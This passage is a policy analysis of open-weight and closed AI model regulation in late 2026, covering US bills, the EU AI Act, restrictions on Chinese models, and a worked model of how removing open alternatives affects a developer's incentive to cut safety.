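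David Sacks objects that testing would be slow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Sacks's prediction that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Kahn favors regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

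Sacks's point about China is stronger for open weights than for restaurants. An American regulator can stop Meta from publishing a model, but it can't do much about a model that a company in Beijing has put online. A test that only American developers had to pass could leave customers with Chinese models as their main open alternative.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) accepts the security argument but notes that a rich lab can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It favors exempting less capable models, provided AI companies don't set the thresholds alone. It also doubts that keeping weights closed does more than delay determined attackers, since they can steal a model or train their own.

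The United States had no compulsory federal test for AI models at the start of December 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using it to license models. The Next Web says the system reportedly didn't cover open models when it launched.

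Congress has several bills that go further:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more.
- The FRONTIER Act would put independent assessors inside the largest developers. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the revised outline covers companies that spent at least $5 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
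- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

The financial thresholds in the last two bills would mostly apply to closed developers. Z.ai spent about $320 million on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would spend $1.9 billion over three years, well under the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A developer that gives its weights away might never earn $500 million from them, and it couldn't shut down other people's copies anyway. These bills would give customers better information about their current supplier, but little about the open model they might move to.

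All of this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author may go ahead without her Republican partner.

The European Union comes closest to a common rule for open and closed models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some paperwork, but not from these duties. The developer runs the tests itself and doesn't need a regulator's approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that don't comply, which gives European customers a partial substitute for leaving a developer over safety.

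China's 2023 rules for generative AI services also apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules emphasise conventional software issues more than testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

### What the US government has done about Chinese models

Despite months of discussion, American companies could still use Chinese open-weight models in early December. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July officials were weighing mostly indirect options, such as limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. Officials had also considered adding more Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. Z.ai was already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, but Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the July attack.

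The main restriction covers only one developer and part of the government. On 24 July, the same day as the open letter in favour of open weights, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, and that the department made it public only in October. One reason the department gave was that DeepSeek stores user data in China. A self-hosted copy doesn't send data there, but the order makes no general exception for self-hosting. Agencies can ask for relief.

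The DHS order that federal agencies remove DeepSeek from their systems doesn't affect private use (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). But a software company that sells a product to those agencies can't move that product to DeepSeek, however angry it is with its current supplier.

In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused Chinese companies of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

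Two proposals would extend the limits on government use. The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese models, and software that relies on them, out of federal agencies. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers or anything substantially derived from them (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Negotiators hadn't published the final defence bill by early December, but Eastland expected it to include new limits on chip sales to China (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

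The administration has also discussed making companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* presents this as a way to discourage their use without a ban. The requirement would make moving to GLM more embarrassing for the support firm. But if it covered all AI suppliers, including closed ones, it could help customers punish a developer, because anyone could check whether a firm that had pledged to leave had actually left.

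### The arguments over a ban

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. The committee thinks models could be worse, because other companies can rename them and build them into new products. It also fears that firms will come to depend on models whose developers answer to Beijing.

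Its November report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees didn't establish that a Chinese model had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies they examined.

The committee also cites a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But Amodei's objection to bans applies here, since banning law-abiding firms from using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped the attacker.

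A ban would do more to reduce the risks from dependence and hidden flaws, because those risks arise when an honest company uses the model. A targeted rule for power stations might be worthwhile even if a general ban isn't, and the support firm could still leave its supplier.

Supporters of restrictions also know that customers need an alternative. A committee aide quoted on Slashdot said investigators were asking whether American firms had to choose between expensive or restricted US models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees want a national effort to build American open-weight models.

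Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a bargain. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This could give customers a safer alternative. However, the companies that customers might want to punish would be the ones building it, and they would have a strong incentive to publish models just too weak to replace their best products.

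### How a ban changes the threat to leave

If the worked example has no open model and no rival, no customers leave after the breach, because their only alternative is to go without AI. The developer has the whole market and earns $14.3 million in an honest year, so cheating is worth it in any year when it would earn more than that.

The table compares this with the other cases. The last two columns show average safety across kept and broken promises, using the same two ranges of possible gains from cheating as before.

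| Alternatives | Developer's customers who leave | Yearly gain that would tempt it | Safety if it keeps, then breaks, its promise | Expected safety, gains up to $100 million | Expected safety, gains up to $250 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open model at 0.4 | 29% | Above $67 million | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Open model at 0.65 | All | Above $120 million | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
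| No open model, no rival | None | Above $14 million | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| No open model, closed rival at 0.85 | 67% | Above $205 million | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With a ban, customers can no longer threaten to leave, but expected safety is still higher than with the 0.4 model. This is because the 30% of customers who had chosen the cheap model now have to use the closed one, which is safer even after the breach. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of a ban, since it counts an honest firm's use of an open model as fully dangerous and assumes that the closed developer won't raise its prices once its cheap competition is gone.

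It also assumes that the developer stops at 0.7. Without an open model for customers to switch to, the developer could cut safety to 0.5 or 0.3, and customers would stay as long as its model was still worth having. This is the main reason a ban could backfire even if it removed some real risks.

A safer closed rival changes the result. Two thirds of customers move to it after the breach, so a ban on open-weight models would do little harm to their bargaining power. But customers would then depend on closed developers not all lowering their standards together, and on the government not restricting the rival. The June order that took Fable 5 off the market was an export rule. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the order required a licence for access by any foreign person, even inside the United States, and that Anthropic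 couldn't check every user's nationality.

A ban on only Chinese models would leave American open-weight models available. If the best of these had the same safety of 0.4 but were less useful or more expensive, so that *D* fell from 30 to 10, only 7% of the developer's customers would leave after a breach. The gain needed to tempt the developer would fall from $67 million to $32 million.

### Losing the alternative without a ban

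China may restrict the models first. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some of the most advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the thresholds include two trillion parameters and a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to start registering covered technologies immediately. It isn't yet clear what counts as exporting a model.

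The proposal would not restrict access through APIs. If Beijing stopped new weights from leaving the country, foreign customers could still use the models that way, but they would have to pay the developer and send it their data. The support firm would lose the option of leaving one careless company without paying another. It could keep any weights it had already downloaded, but they would become outdated as the closed models improved.

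Closed developers can weaken open-weight models by making their own models harder to copy. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October. The company said these had cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%. Amodei thinks distillation helps bring Chinese models within months of the American frontier. If he is right, successful defences will make the next open-weight models less useful than they would have been, and customers unhappy with Anthropic will have a weaker alternative.
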